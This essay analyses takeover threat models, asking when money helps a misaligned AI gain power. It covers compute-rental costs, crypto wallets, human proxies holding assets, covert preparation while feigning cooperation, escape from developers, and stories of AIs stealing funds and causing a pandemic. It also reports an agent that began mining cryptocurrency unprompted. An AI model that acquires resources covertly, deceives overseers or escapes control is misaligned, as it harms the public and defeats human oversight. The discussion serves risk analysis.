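# When money matters to a misaligned AI seeking power

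## What money can do for an AI system

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems end up controlling the world against the wishes of the people in it. Many accounts of how this might happen include a stage at which the AI acquires a great deal of money, but many others do not. The difference matters because an AI that has to earn, hold and spend money must go through banks, payment companies and cloud providers, where people could stop it. Controls at those points will do much less if the AI can take over without money.

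In May 2024, a short exchange on LessWrong, a forum much used by people who work on AI risk, concerned the role of money in an AI takeover. Logan Zoellner's post *an effective ai safety initiative* (2024) proposed an emergency line for reporting hacked accounts. Zoellner expected the first malevolent AI to be barely more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and to support itself by fraud, using the proceeds to rent chips. The post originally claimed that in virtually every realistic takeover story, the AI gets onto the internet, makes a great deal of money and then uses it to gather what it needs for the final step.

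Another forum member replied that they could not think of any story of that type. They argued that the AI will probably get a lot of control anyway, or can go straight to killing everyone, and that it is not clear how the money helps that much. They quoted a counterexample from Gwern's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story whose AI rejects earning money honestly as too slow. Zoellner agreed to change the wording, and the post now describes the AI accumulating "resources (money, host computers, AWS GPU credits, etc)". The critic agreed that this broader claim was much more accurate, but maintained that money alone leaves out a lot of scenarios.

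The reply combines three objections that depend on different facts. The first, that people will hand over control, is a prediction about people, and it could come true of a fairly mediocre system if companies and governments found it convenient. The second, that the AI can skip the earning stage, assumes a system strong enough to defeat humanity with what it already has. The third, the doubt about how money helps, would apply even if the other two failed, because a rich AI with no authority and no overwhelming weapon still has to find something to buy that makes it more powerful. Zoellner's small-time fraudster has no authority and cannot skip the earning stage, so the case for money depends entirely on what the rented chips would do for it.

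### The terms

The table gives the vocabulary that the rest of the discussion relies on. The examples are illustrations, and none describes an existing system.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | An AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject | A system trained to raise customer-satisfaction scores that comes to pursue the scores for their own sake and obstructs anyone who tries to correct it |
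| Roughly human-level system | An AI about as able as a skilled professional at most mental work, though it may be faster and run in many copies | Ten thousand copies of a competent engineer who also knows law and accounting |
| Superintelligence | An AI far more able than the best humans in nearly every field that matters | A system that settles in a week engineering problems that would occupy the best laboratories for decades |
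| Takeoff | The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence; fast if it takes weeks or months, slow if it takes years or decades | Fast: human level in March, superintelligence by June. Slow: fifteen years between the two |
| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead large enough to overcome all opposition and take control of the world | A system that could disable every army before any of them responded |
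| Major strategic advantage | A lead large enough to do catastrophic harm but not to take control outright | A system that could cause a devastating pandemic, after which the surviving governments could still shut it down |
| Unipolar world | A world in which one actor dominates | One AI system that no state or rival system can resist |
| Multipolar world | A world in which several actors, human or AI, hold power and none dominates | Several states and companies with AI systems of similar strength |
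| Delegated authority | The right to act, spend or decide that people give to an AI system and can in principle withdraw | A purchasing assistant with a company card and a monthly limit |
| Compute | The processing power that training and running an AI system require | A data centre full of AI chips |
| Crux | A belief such that changing one's mind about it would change one's conclusion | "Takeoff will take years", for someone who expects AI systems to build up savings |

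The two kinds of strategic advantage correspond loosely to two grades of harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but recovery is possible, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. A major strategic advantage is enough for catastrophic harm, but permanent human disempowerment, which they count as existential, would ordinarily require a decisive one. An AI might therefore need far less money to do terrible damage than to rule, and money might still help it do that damage even if it were useless for ruling.

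### Money and resources

Money is a transferable claim that other parties accept in exchange for goods, work or compute, so an AI can use it only when someone agrees to take it. Resources are things an AI could use directly, such as chips, energy, machines and human effort, whether or not it paid for them. For example, a chip will run a program no matter who legally owns the chip.

Zoellner's revised list mixes resources with claims on resources. Host computers are resources, and money is a claim that nearly any seller will accept. Cloud credits fall in between because they are a claim on a single company (Amazon, in the case of AWS credits), and they lose all their value to the AI if that company closes the account.

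The general argument for expecting AI systems to seek power is about resources. Grey and Segerie define power seeking as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources that help achieve goals, whatever those goals are. They illustrate it with an experiment in which AI agents played hide-and-seek and earned points only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to lock movable blocks into barriers, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over them. Controlling useful objects helped the agents even though the game had no owners or market. The experiment therefore can't show what a system would do where owners exist and object to losing their property.

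Where resources have owners, money is useful to an AI that wants to keep its options open, because it can buy almost anything. But spending it depends on other people. A seller has to accept the payment, a bank or ledger has to record it, and usually a legal system has to enforce the contract. A bank can freeze the account, a supplier can cancel the order, and a government can forbid the sale. So an AI that buys its resources, however rich it is, relies on the continued cooperation of people who would withdraw it if they knew what the AI was doing.

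### When money adds to an AI's power

Money makes an AI more powerful, with respect to a given need, when all of the following hold:

- Someone owns what the AI needs and will sell it.
- The AI can hold money and spend it, either directly or through people and firms that act for it.
- Buying is cheaper or quicker than taking the thing, persuading someone to hand it over, or making it.
- There is time to accumulate the sum.
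- Other parties will still honour the claim when the AI comes to use it.

The conditions apply separately to each thing the AI needs, so money might be very useful to it for hiring people but nearly useless for getting chips. The conditions also tend to weaken before they fail, because scarcity usually means a higher price or a longer wait, and only sometimes that sellers refuse outright.

### A thousand accelerators for a month

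Suppose an AI wants to run many more copies of itself and needs a thousand accelerators (the specialised chips that do the heavy calculation in AI) for thirty days, or 720,000 chip-hours. Rental prices are usually compared using the H100, an older Nvidia chip still in wide use. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of more than a hundred buyers, sellers and providers, put the H100's price on a one-year rental contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised rate was $3.53. At these rates, the thirty days would cost between $1.2 million and $2.5 million. The range is rough because the rates belong to different kinds of contract, but an ordinary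 small company could raise that much.

Raising the money would not have been enough in early 2026, because there was little compute left to rent. On-demand capacity, which customers rent by the hour with no commitment, had sold out for every type of chip. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or the similar H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Buyers couldn't simply bid more, because providers of on-demand chips set a fixed price and seldom change it, even in a shortage. Even the richest buyers ran short. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that she spent much of her time hunting for near-term compute and that the company was shelving projects for lack of it.

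Buyers could get around the shortage, but doing so was expensive. Some were competing to pay $14 an hour for newer Nvidia chips on Amazon's spot market, where spare capacity sells at a fluctuating price. At that rate, the thousand chips would cost about $10 million for the month, if that many were available. Most large providers preferred to rent out capacity for a year or more, and a year of a thousand H100s at the March price comes to about $20.6 million, even for a buyer who wanted only a month. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals itself and sells data on the market, so it has some interest in making the shortage sound dramatic, but OpenAI's complaints are consistent with its account. The shortage may not have lasted. By the end of November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Whether a buyer with enough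 money could rent a thousand chips for a month seems to have changed within a year, for reasons unrelated to any AI's abilities.

A provider that has the chips will still want a customer it can identify and bill. Grey and Segerie discuss this under autonomous replication, which they define as an AI's ability to make money, acquire compute, install copies of itself there and adapt to obstacles without human help. In September 2025 they listed passing identity checks among the few tasks where models still fell short, along with setting up lasting installations and getting past realistic security. They thought models might overcome these barriers within a few generations, and models have improved a good deal since. Still, an AI with two million dollars and nobody to sign for it may be unable to rent anything. A system that already handles purchasing for a technology company could place the same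 order in an afternoon with no money of its own, because it could buy on the company's authority.

Buying chips also makes sense only if it works better than the alternatives. AI developers now contract for clusters of roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's newest chips at a time, so a thousand chips would be about four per cent of a cluster at the low end of that range. A misaligned system working inside such a company might find it easiest to persuade a manager that an experiment deserves the chips. A more capable system might steal them, or rewrite its own software so that it needed far fewer. These alternatives have drawbacks that buying avoids, such as questions from managers and the risk that owners notice the theft. Whether buying is the better option depends mostly on how good the AI is at persuasion, theft and software engineering.

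A single system that earned $10,000 a month after expenses would have to save for about fourteen years to pay for the month at the March 2026 price. A hundred copies that each earned as much would need about seven weeks. Zoellner's post treats this as a problem of growth that depends on the ratio of resources gained to resources spent, which it compares to the reproduction number of an epidemic. If the ratio is low enough, the AI eventually dies out. However, the hundred copies may not each find enough work to earn $10,000 a month. In *lc's shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user lc argues that earning power depends on ability relative to the competition. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, would probably have made its owner a millionaire in 2011, but a business built on it now would immediately lose to people with newer models. By the same reasoning, a small AI with no backers would be bidding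 for resources against much larger ones backed by national governments.

Last, the purchase has to stand until the AI has finished using the chips. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. An AI that paid a deposit then for the next free slot would have waited several months, during which its bank, its supplier or the police might have learned who the customer was. The risk continues after delivery, because the provider keeps physical control of rented machines and can switch them off while the AI is using them.

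### The beliefs that divide the main views

Each condition depends on one or more cruxes. Whether anyone will sell to the AI depends a good deal on how many actors hold power. A multipolar world has many owners, some of whom will ask few questions, whereas in a unipolar world the dominant actor can close the market. Whether the AI can hold and spend money depends on how much authority people delegate to it and on whether it has to hide. Whether buying works better than the other routes depends mainly on the AI's capabilities. The time it has to accumulate money depends on the speed of takeoff and on its patience, since an AI whose goals can wait has longer to save. But patience makes the last condition harder to meet, because the longer an AI holds its wealth, the longer it needs banks, courts and governments to keep recognising that wealth.

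People who combine these beliefs differently reach different views of money. Some think it is decisive for roughly human-level systems, which have to buy most of what they need because they can't seize or invent it. Others think a superintelligence could do without money because it would have faster ways to get anything that is for sale. A third group thinks lawful wealth would serve even a misaligned AI better than seizure would, at least while humans can still fight back. And some expect people to give AI systems so much authority that it will hardly matter whether the systems own anything.

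## Why money looks decisive for systems of roughly human ability

A system about as able as a skilled professional can't invent a weapon that no army could resist or talk most owners into giving their property away. It can do plenty of skilled mental work, but it needs many things that mental work alone doesn't produce. People in that position sell their work and buy what they need. The argument for money as the bottleneck is that a misaligned AI of similar ability would have to do the same.

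### What it needs and why it would have to pay

The system can't run without compute. Making chips requires fabrication plants that cost billions of dollars and take years to build, and a few thousand extra engineers would not shorten that time by much. Stealing compute is more plausible than making chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws on its own. But a theft large enough to matter takes capacity away from paying customers, who will complain. Renting attracts less attention, because a provider that is paid on time has much less reason to look at what its machines are doing.

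The system also needs people, or robots that people build and maintain, to install servers, receive deliveries and attend meetings. It might get a few helpers by threatening them, but each would have a strong motive to go to the police, so the risk of discovery would grow with the workforce. Wages give people a reason to keep working. They also buy work from people who would refuse if they knew its purpose, since an electrician wiring a warehouse seldom asks what it is for.

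Physical goods such as servers, vehicles and laboratory equipment depend on supply chains of thousands of firms. To replace even one of those firms, the system would first have to buy a factory. Taking goods by force on that scale would require something like an army. With money, the system can buy what the whole chain produces at the going price, except for goods such as weapons and dangerous pathogens, which sellers may supply only to licensed customers.

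Legal standing is harder to get. An AI system can't own a building, sue a supplier that cheats it or open a bank account in its own name. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that pay for their own operation, attributes their difficulty with ordinary banks to their lack of a natural person's identity. Only legislatures and courts can grant legal personality, and an AI that impersonates a person risks losing everything the first time someone seriously checks its identity. An AI with money can instead pay people who have legal standing, such as directors, lawyers and owners of record, to hold assets on paper and defend them in court. But these people then have the legal right to keep the assets, and the AI can't sue them.

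The case for money is weakest when it comes to political support. An AI can't cast votes or issue permits, and it can't start by seizing a government, because that is the outcome it is trying to reach. Money can pay for lobbying, advertising and jobs that politicians don't want to lose, but it doesn't buy much loyalty. A government that has welcomed an investor for years can turn on it within days if the public becomes frightened.

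### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat all of humanity combined, because there could be so many of them. He assumed that they would work together and set aside why they would attack. He claimed that a population of skilled workers comparable in size to humanity's, and able to build up comparable resources, would threaten civilisation even if no member was exceptional.

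The numbers come from the gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it. Using figures based on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky supposed that the first human-level system would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves.

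The developer pays for these first copies, so they don't need any income of their own. A reader asked Karnofsky what would happen if training had used up the developer's budget. He replied that a company able to raise a large sum for a speculative project could probably raise at least as much again once the project had worked. The AIs' own earnings matter at later stages, though for most of these Karnofsky also describes a way to do without them.

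| Stage | What the AIs' earnings pay for | Another way to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Several hundred million copies | Nothing, since the developer pays | None needed |
| Billions of copies | More hardware, bought or rented | Research that lets the same hardware run more copies |
| A base that people can't shut down | Servers and property, which human allies hold in their own names | Secret use of the developer's servers, or a deal with a government |
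| Growth of the base | More property, more compute and factories | Help from people in powerful positions, won by threats or promises |
| Enough strength to win | Robots and military equipment | Control of other people's computers, or of weapons that AIs already operate |

On this account, the first several hundred million AIs would exist before they earned anything, but they would not yet be independent, because they would run on the developer's machines at the developer's expense and the developer could switch them off. A base that human allies own on paper is much harder for the authorities to recognise. Karnofsky thought a fairly modest amount of such property could house a huge number of AIs.

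Income matters most in a variant where people are cautious and keep human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers, because this leaves a great deal of compute for an escaped system to rent. Karnofsky described this world with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman: "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single escaped system would begin with a few copies on stolen machines and a few human allies. It would then earn money, rent servers and earn more. To an outsider, this could look like a group of people running a trading firm.

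The growth could be quick if the assumptions hold. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so it could run at most ten copies if each needs as much computation as Karnofsky assumes. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour for the chip, each copy would cost at least 24 cents an hour. Cotra's central estimate of the computation needed is about ten times higher, which would raise the cost to at least $2.35 an hour. Either figure is far below a skilled wage, so a copy that earned such a wage could pay for several others.

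But the wage would fall, because hundreds of millions of new workers would push down the price of whatever they sold. The earnings of today's systems are also a poor guide to what a human-level system could earn. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the AIs cooperate. When another reader questioned that assumption, Karnofsky said there was no clear answer, though he thought shared goals were reasonably likely among systems that people had trained in very similar ways. If their goals differed, the AIs would probably need money to deal with one another as well as with people.

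### Catastrophe without conquest

Karnofsky's AIs are trying to win outright. Kaj Sotala argued in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) that discussions of AI risk concentrate too much on that case. A major strategic advantage is enough to cause a catastrophe, by which Sotala meant serious harm on a global scale with ten million deaths or more. Grey and Segerie set their threshold about eighty times higher, at a tenth of humanity.

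The distinction also affects when an AI would act. If a patient AI can gain only by taking over the whole world, it should cooperate until it is sure of winning. Sotala pointed out that this reasoning fails when there are rivals. If two AIs could each take over given enough time to prepare, the longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each may do best to act early, even with a slim chance of success. Another AI might only be trying to get free of its developers and protect itself from stronger systems. In both cases, an AI could turn on people while it still had only modest resources.

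Sotala listed biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation as capabilities that could give an AI a major advantage, and left room for others. He did not list wealth, but one can argue for adding it because a rich AI could hire people who have the listed skills. His gradual takeover scenario also gives some support for adding it. In that scenario, companies and governments hand functions over to AIs because it is profitable, until society depends on them. The AIs gain a major advantage from their place in the economy, without any special talent for attack. Sotala's earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), described this process as self-reinforcing, because the incentive to give AIs control increases as they make up more of the economy. Still, these AIs are powerful largely because people let them make the decisions, and it isn't obvious that they would need to own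 anything.

Money may not be enough by itself. Sotala observed that a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war, but such authority is not for sale. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people. Wealth is probably enough for a major advantage only if the AI has the skills to turn it into something dangerous, or can find people who do.

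An AI that falls short of the threshold might still cause harm in the long run. Sotala worried that a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make cooperation harder, so that the next uncontrolled AI would do more damage.

### Wallets that a program can control

All of this assumes that an AI can hold money. Cryptocurrency makes that much easier, because a program can control a crypto wallet without being a legal person. Anyone who has the wallet's private key, which is a secret number, can sign the messages that move its coins. The computers that maintain the blockchain (the shared public record of transactions) check only that the signature is valid, not whether a person, a company or a program produced it. The payment therefore goes through even though a court might not recognise the program as the owner of the coins.

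Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, argue that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, since someone who can acquire crypto can acquire most other resources. They identify four features that make it risky in the hands of AI agents:

- **Sovereignty.** No bank stands between the payer and the recipient, so the authorities generally can't freeze an account or stop a payment.
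- **Immutability.** Nobody can normally reverse a completed payment. The same goes for smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that pay out automatically when certain conditions hold. A harmful contract could go on working after its creators had shut down the AI that wrote it.
- **Pseudonymity.** Accounts have addresses instead of names. Investigators may be unable to tell which AI is behind a transaction, or whether an AI is involved at all.
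- **Trustless transactions.** A smart contract can guarantee payment to a supplier who doesn't know or trust the customer. An honest seller of compute might therefore serve a misaligned AI without realising it.

Marino and Juels conclude that harmful agents with crypto would be harder to stop, harder to identify and better able to attract helpers. Their evidence from real agents is more limited. One agent mistakenly sent someone $450,000 in tokens instead of $100. Another lost $100,000 to an attacker who manipulated it. Both cases show that irreversible payments are also a hazard for the AI, since no bank can undo its errors. A third case is more relevant to power seeking. Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, found that an agent they were developing had set out to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to.

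Marino and Juels acknowledge limits to their argument. An AI that wants ordinary money for its coins will usually have to go through an exchange, and many exchanges must identify their customers. Investigators can sometimes use the public record of transactions to work out who is behind an address. The Ethereum network has at least once undone transactions that were supposed to be permanent. Marino and Juels also acknowledge that some people see crypto crimes by AI agents as familiar crimes with a new perpetrator, and that better training may make agents safe enough for the problem to shrink. They answer the first objection by arguing that agents operate at a larger scale than human criminals and can go wrong in ways that nobody intended.

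Allen and colleagues briefly discuss the same danger in a much broader survey, published in June 2026 by the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research consortium. They use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for AI agents that nobody can shut down, including ones with their own wallets. They worry that no one has the authority or the means to intervene on a network without an owner. The law offers limited help, because US financial rules apply mainly to businesses that exchange or administer cryptocurrency, and it is unclear whom the authorities would pursue if no human directs an agent's payments. The survey is not independent support for Marino and Juels, however, because Juels helped to write both. He is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, a blockchain company, and IC3's industry partners helped to fund the survey.

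In their survey, Allen and colleagues also reject the popular claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets the agent pay without asking a human each time, but whoever runs the servers can still turn the agent off. They also report that the new payment systems for agents rely overwhelmingly on stablecoins, tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. Circle and Tether, the companies behind the two best-known stablecoins, can freeze these tokens and have done so to enforce sanctions. An AI that bought compute with the most convenient currency would therefore be using one that a company can block. It could hold bitcoin instead, but bitcoin's value swings widely and fewer sellers accept it.

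Few agents seem to support themselves with their own earnings so far. The more common product is a wallet that an agent uses under its owner's rules, such as the kit described in OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026). *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes a rarer case, Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets and issue tokens to cover their running costs. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) sorts existing work on agents and blockchains into categories, and the one that includes self-funding agents is among the emptiest.

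### Whether money can buy enough compute

People already use crypto tokens to buy and sell computing power for AI, as Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain*. The best objection to the case for money is that an AI might not be able to buy much computing power this way. A few companies control most of the advanced chips and sell mainly to very large customers, so a newcomer with a fortune might find nothing for sale, as some buyers did in early 2026. If the AI did find a seller, an order big enough to matter would make it one of that seller's most conspicuous customers.

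At ten copies per chip, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would need at least thirty million H100s. Renting those chips for a year at the March 2026 price would cost more than $600 billion, and no seller could free up that many without disappointing its existing customers. An AI could hardly rent enough compute for such a population in secret. It would do better to be the model that a leading developer was already running, because it would then need no money for compute and would mainly have to avoid being caught misusing it.

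Some networks outside the big providers let thousands of people rent out their own chips, often at lower prices. Allen and colleagues think these networks are likely to be cheaper for small jobs, such as running a model, but may work poorly for very large ones, because the chips communicate over the public internet. Training a leading model is a very large job, whereas running many separate copies is easier to divide up, provided that each copy fits on the machines available in one place. An AI that rented from small owners might therefore be able to run many copies of itself without being able to train a more capable successor.

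But smaller harms need far less compute. In the earlier example, a thousand H100s cost between $1.2 million and $2.5 million for a month. They could run up to 10,000 copies if each needs as much compute as Karnofsky assumes, or about 1,000 at Cotra's central estimate. The first figure is comparable to the staff of a large company, and the second to that of a small one. A workforce of either size could not overpower a state, but it could commit fraud, break into computers or spread propaganda on a scale that few criminal groups can match. The concentration of compute does little to prevent this, because an order of that size is unremarkable and small owners could supply part of it.

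It is much less certain that the same staff could cause ten million deaths. More money for chips might not be enough, because ten thousand competent workers could still lack a rare skill or a controlled material. At scales between these modest operations and Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies, the limit on an AI's growth would depend on how readily sellers accept large new customers. When chips are plentiful, the AI might be able to grow about as fast as its income allowed. In a shortage like the one in early 2026, a trusted position inside a company that already had chips would help it more than a large bank balance.

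## Whether a superintelligence could do without money

A shortage of chips for sale matters only to an AI that has to buy them. Many people who worry about superintelligence think it wouldn't have to buy them. They expect it to get what it needs by taking it, inventing it or talking people into handing it over, and to use money only when buying is quickest. We can call this the bypass view, because the AI goes around the market.

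### One superpower among six

The view draws heavily on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the book's sixth chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The right-hand column below adds what the AI might not need to buy if it had each one.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover | What the AI might not have to buy |
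|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Some of the hardware it would otherwise need |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Expert advice |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do | Some of the labour it would otherwise hire |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control | Rented compute |
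| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Finished weapons and machines, though perhaps not their parts |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover | Nothing, since this superpower pays for the purchases |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. That is a very demanding standard for making money, but the AI may never need to meet it, because one superpower can produce others. An AI that was extremely good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked. Another AI could start with hacking or technology research and never become especially good at business.

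Members of the reading group disagreed about how much an AI could achieve with the economic superpower alone. One worried about a trading AI that gathered trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would permanently shut its stock markets before it let one trader become that dominant. A third was more worried by an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate, because it would know how to deal with the physical world. Machines would also be harder to take away than money, because governments would have to find them before switching them off.

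Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases, and money is useful mainly in the third. During "pre-criticality", researchers build a seed AI that gets steadily better at helping to improve itself. During "recursive self-improvement", the AI does most of that work and its intelligence rises explosively. The developer pays for both phases, so the AI needs an income only if it wants more compute than the developer will give it. During "covert preparation", the AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and escapes if it has to. It may then need money to hire people who don't know what it is doing. During "overt implementation", the AI acts openly and perhaps kills the humans at the start. By then few sellers would knowingly deal with it and no court would enforce its contracts. Anything it had already bought would still work, but its bank balance would be nearly worthless.

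The list of superpowers also leaves a gap that money could fill. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map published by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sets out his central argument as a series of premises, one of which is that a seed superintelligence has the "cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on earth under its control. All six superpowers are cognitive, so the AI would have to get the physical means some other way, and during covert preparation it could well buy them.

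### What the AIs in two takeover stories buy

Clippy, the AI in the story by Gwern that Zoellner's critic quoted, dismisses honest work as too slow, but it doesn't bypass money entirely. By that point it has already stolen several hundred million dollars from a cryptocurrency and is spending it on rented compute at $50 million an hour, a rate that would use up the money in less than a day.

Clippy is in a hurry because it doesn't know whether its developer has noticed its escape. If nobody has noticed, years or even decades of quiet growth would give it better odds, but it decides not to risk waiting. The narrator calls this an understandable mistake and the biggest Clippy ever makes. So the passage is weaker evidence against earning money than it looks, because a Clippy that felt safe might have set up the outsourcing company after all.

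Clippy uses the stolen money to increase its compute more than a hundredfold. With that compute it finds a software flaw that gives it control of about a billion devices, and so it gains more than ten-thousandfold more compute without buying any. It still runs low on funds and steals another half a billion dollars. After that, it trains a successor that matches the best human minds, makes its own hardware and designs nanomachines. Money therefore matters for a few days, while Clippy is an excellent hacker but well short of superintelligence.

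The purchase is also less realistic than it sounds. At the March 2026 contract price for an H100, $50 million an hour would rent about 21 million of the chips. The story is set in an unspecified future with better hardware, but the purchase would still require a far larger rental market than existed in early 2026.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell a slower story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, their AI, Sable, steals a copy of itself from its developer, then obtains 2,000 chips through some mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and capacity diverted from existing server farms. Renting 2,000 H100s for thirty days would cost about $3.4 million at the same March 2026 price. The developer had tested Sable on 200,000 chips, so its first independent base is a hundredth of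 that size.

Over the next two months, copies of Sable earn lawful wages as remote freelancers and scam vulnerable people. Sable bribes researchers, funds laboratories abroad and uses a human intermediary to install advanced robots in a remote barn. In his 2025 Astral Codex Ten review of the book, the blogger Scott Alexander adds that Sable pays for cloud compute with stolen cryptocurrency and puts some of its resources into automated robot factories.

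But Sable gains power by secretly causing a pandemic, not by spending money. People respond by running a smaller version of Sable on every available chip in the world, hoping it will find cures. Companies replace dead workers with robots that Sable controls. According to the review, Sable avoids killing everyone at once because the data centres would fail with nobody to maintain them. Sable becomes a superintelligence only after three years. It then develops molecular factories in about a week and has no further use for people or their money.

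Both AIs, then, spend money before they are superintelligent and before they can make what they need. Yudkowsky and Soares regard that stage as optional. On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they say they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. The developer could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have gone almost straight from the overnight test to superintelligence. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say the story arbitrarily follows one of Sable's many options.

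Alexander also finds much of the middle stage unnecessary, but for a different reason. He expects people to hand AI systems control of the economy because it makes economic sense, with no need for stolen cryptocurrency or a pandemic. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book more harshly, objecting that it relies on vague theory, parables and the Sable story where readers would expect evidence. That limits what either story can prove about money. An author decides whether chips are available and whether a difficult experiment works, so a story can show that a plan is coherent without showing that it is likely.

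### Three claims about needing money

When people say that a superintelligence wouldn't need money, they may mean any of these:

- It would need no money at the end, once it had its own means of production.
- It would need no money at the start, when it had only its developer's machines and whatever it could take.
- It could get money so easily that money would never hold it up.

The claim about the end is close to true by definition. An AI that mines its own ore, builds its own chips and repairs its own power stations doesn't need to buy anything from people. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) defines an AI population as self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would need the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots to build and maintain it all.

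An AI might stop paying people well before then. Cotra argues that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, because otherwise they would destroy themselves too. But she thinks they could plausibly control the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks. An AI in control could order people to do these tasks, although paid workers might do a better job.

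The claim that the AI would need no money at the start is much bolder. In the shortcut where Sable's developer tells it to improve itself, this would require self-improvement to reach superintelligence on the developer's own machines before anyone objected. The new superintelligence would then need a way to gain physical power without hiring or buying anything, for example by taking over existing machines or persuading people to work for nothing. None of this is impossible, but it depends on several specific assumptions about software, security and people, and high intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that they all hold.

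The claim that money would be easy to get is the most believable of the three, since human thieves already steal hundreds of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. However, money can be easy to get and still be useful. Clippy gets its first fortune in about a day, but without the compute that money bought, it might never have found the flaw that gave it a billion devices. If money is both easy to get and necessary, limits on what AIs can earn would do little to stop such a system, but checks on what it buys might still slow it down.

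The amount of money an AI could get easily is also limited. A theft can destroy the value of what was stolen, as in Gwern's story, where the looted cryptocurrency soon becomes worthless. A few hundred million dollars would rent a lot of compute in a normal market, but a chip factory costs billions. An AI that can always steal hundreds of millions can't necessarily raise billions, and a sale large enough to raise that much might alert the people the AI was hiding from.

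### Turning money and intelligence into machines

Opponents of the bypass view argue that building factories and energy supplies and running experiments takes time, however clever the designer is. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how much time, and predicts that rapid growth in physical production will start later than rapid growth in AI abilities and be slower at first. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, but building millions of robots would take years, even from a perfect design.

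The note divides the growth into three stages. At first, AI systems direct human workers, perhaps through cameras and earpieces. Better management and a larger manual workforce might together raise physical output about tenfold. Next, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines build copies of themselves much faster than any factory could. People do nearly all the physical work in the first stage, and a misaligned AI that depended on them would have to pay, force or deceive them, or already have authority over them.

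Forethought used two methods to estimate how fast robots could multiply. US manufacturing produces value each year worth about half its physical capital, which implies that the capital could reproduce itself in roughly two years, or about one with excellent AI management. The other method starts from a robot that costs about $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but having to build new factories raises the estimate to about a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

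A year per doubling is fast for an economy but slow for an AI that wants to act soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She thought manufacturers might now be able to make about 10,000 capable humanoid robots in a year, and growing from that number to ten million would take ten doublings. Forethought expects growth to speed up, with the rate doubling after every one to five doublings. If the first doubling took a year, all ten would take between two and seven and a half years. Converted car factories and specialised robots could shorten this, but the calculation assumes robots that can already do the work, which current ones can't.

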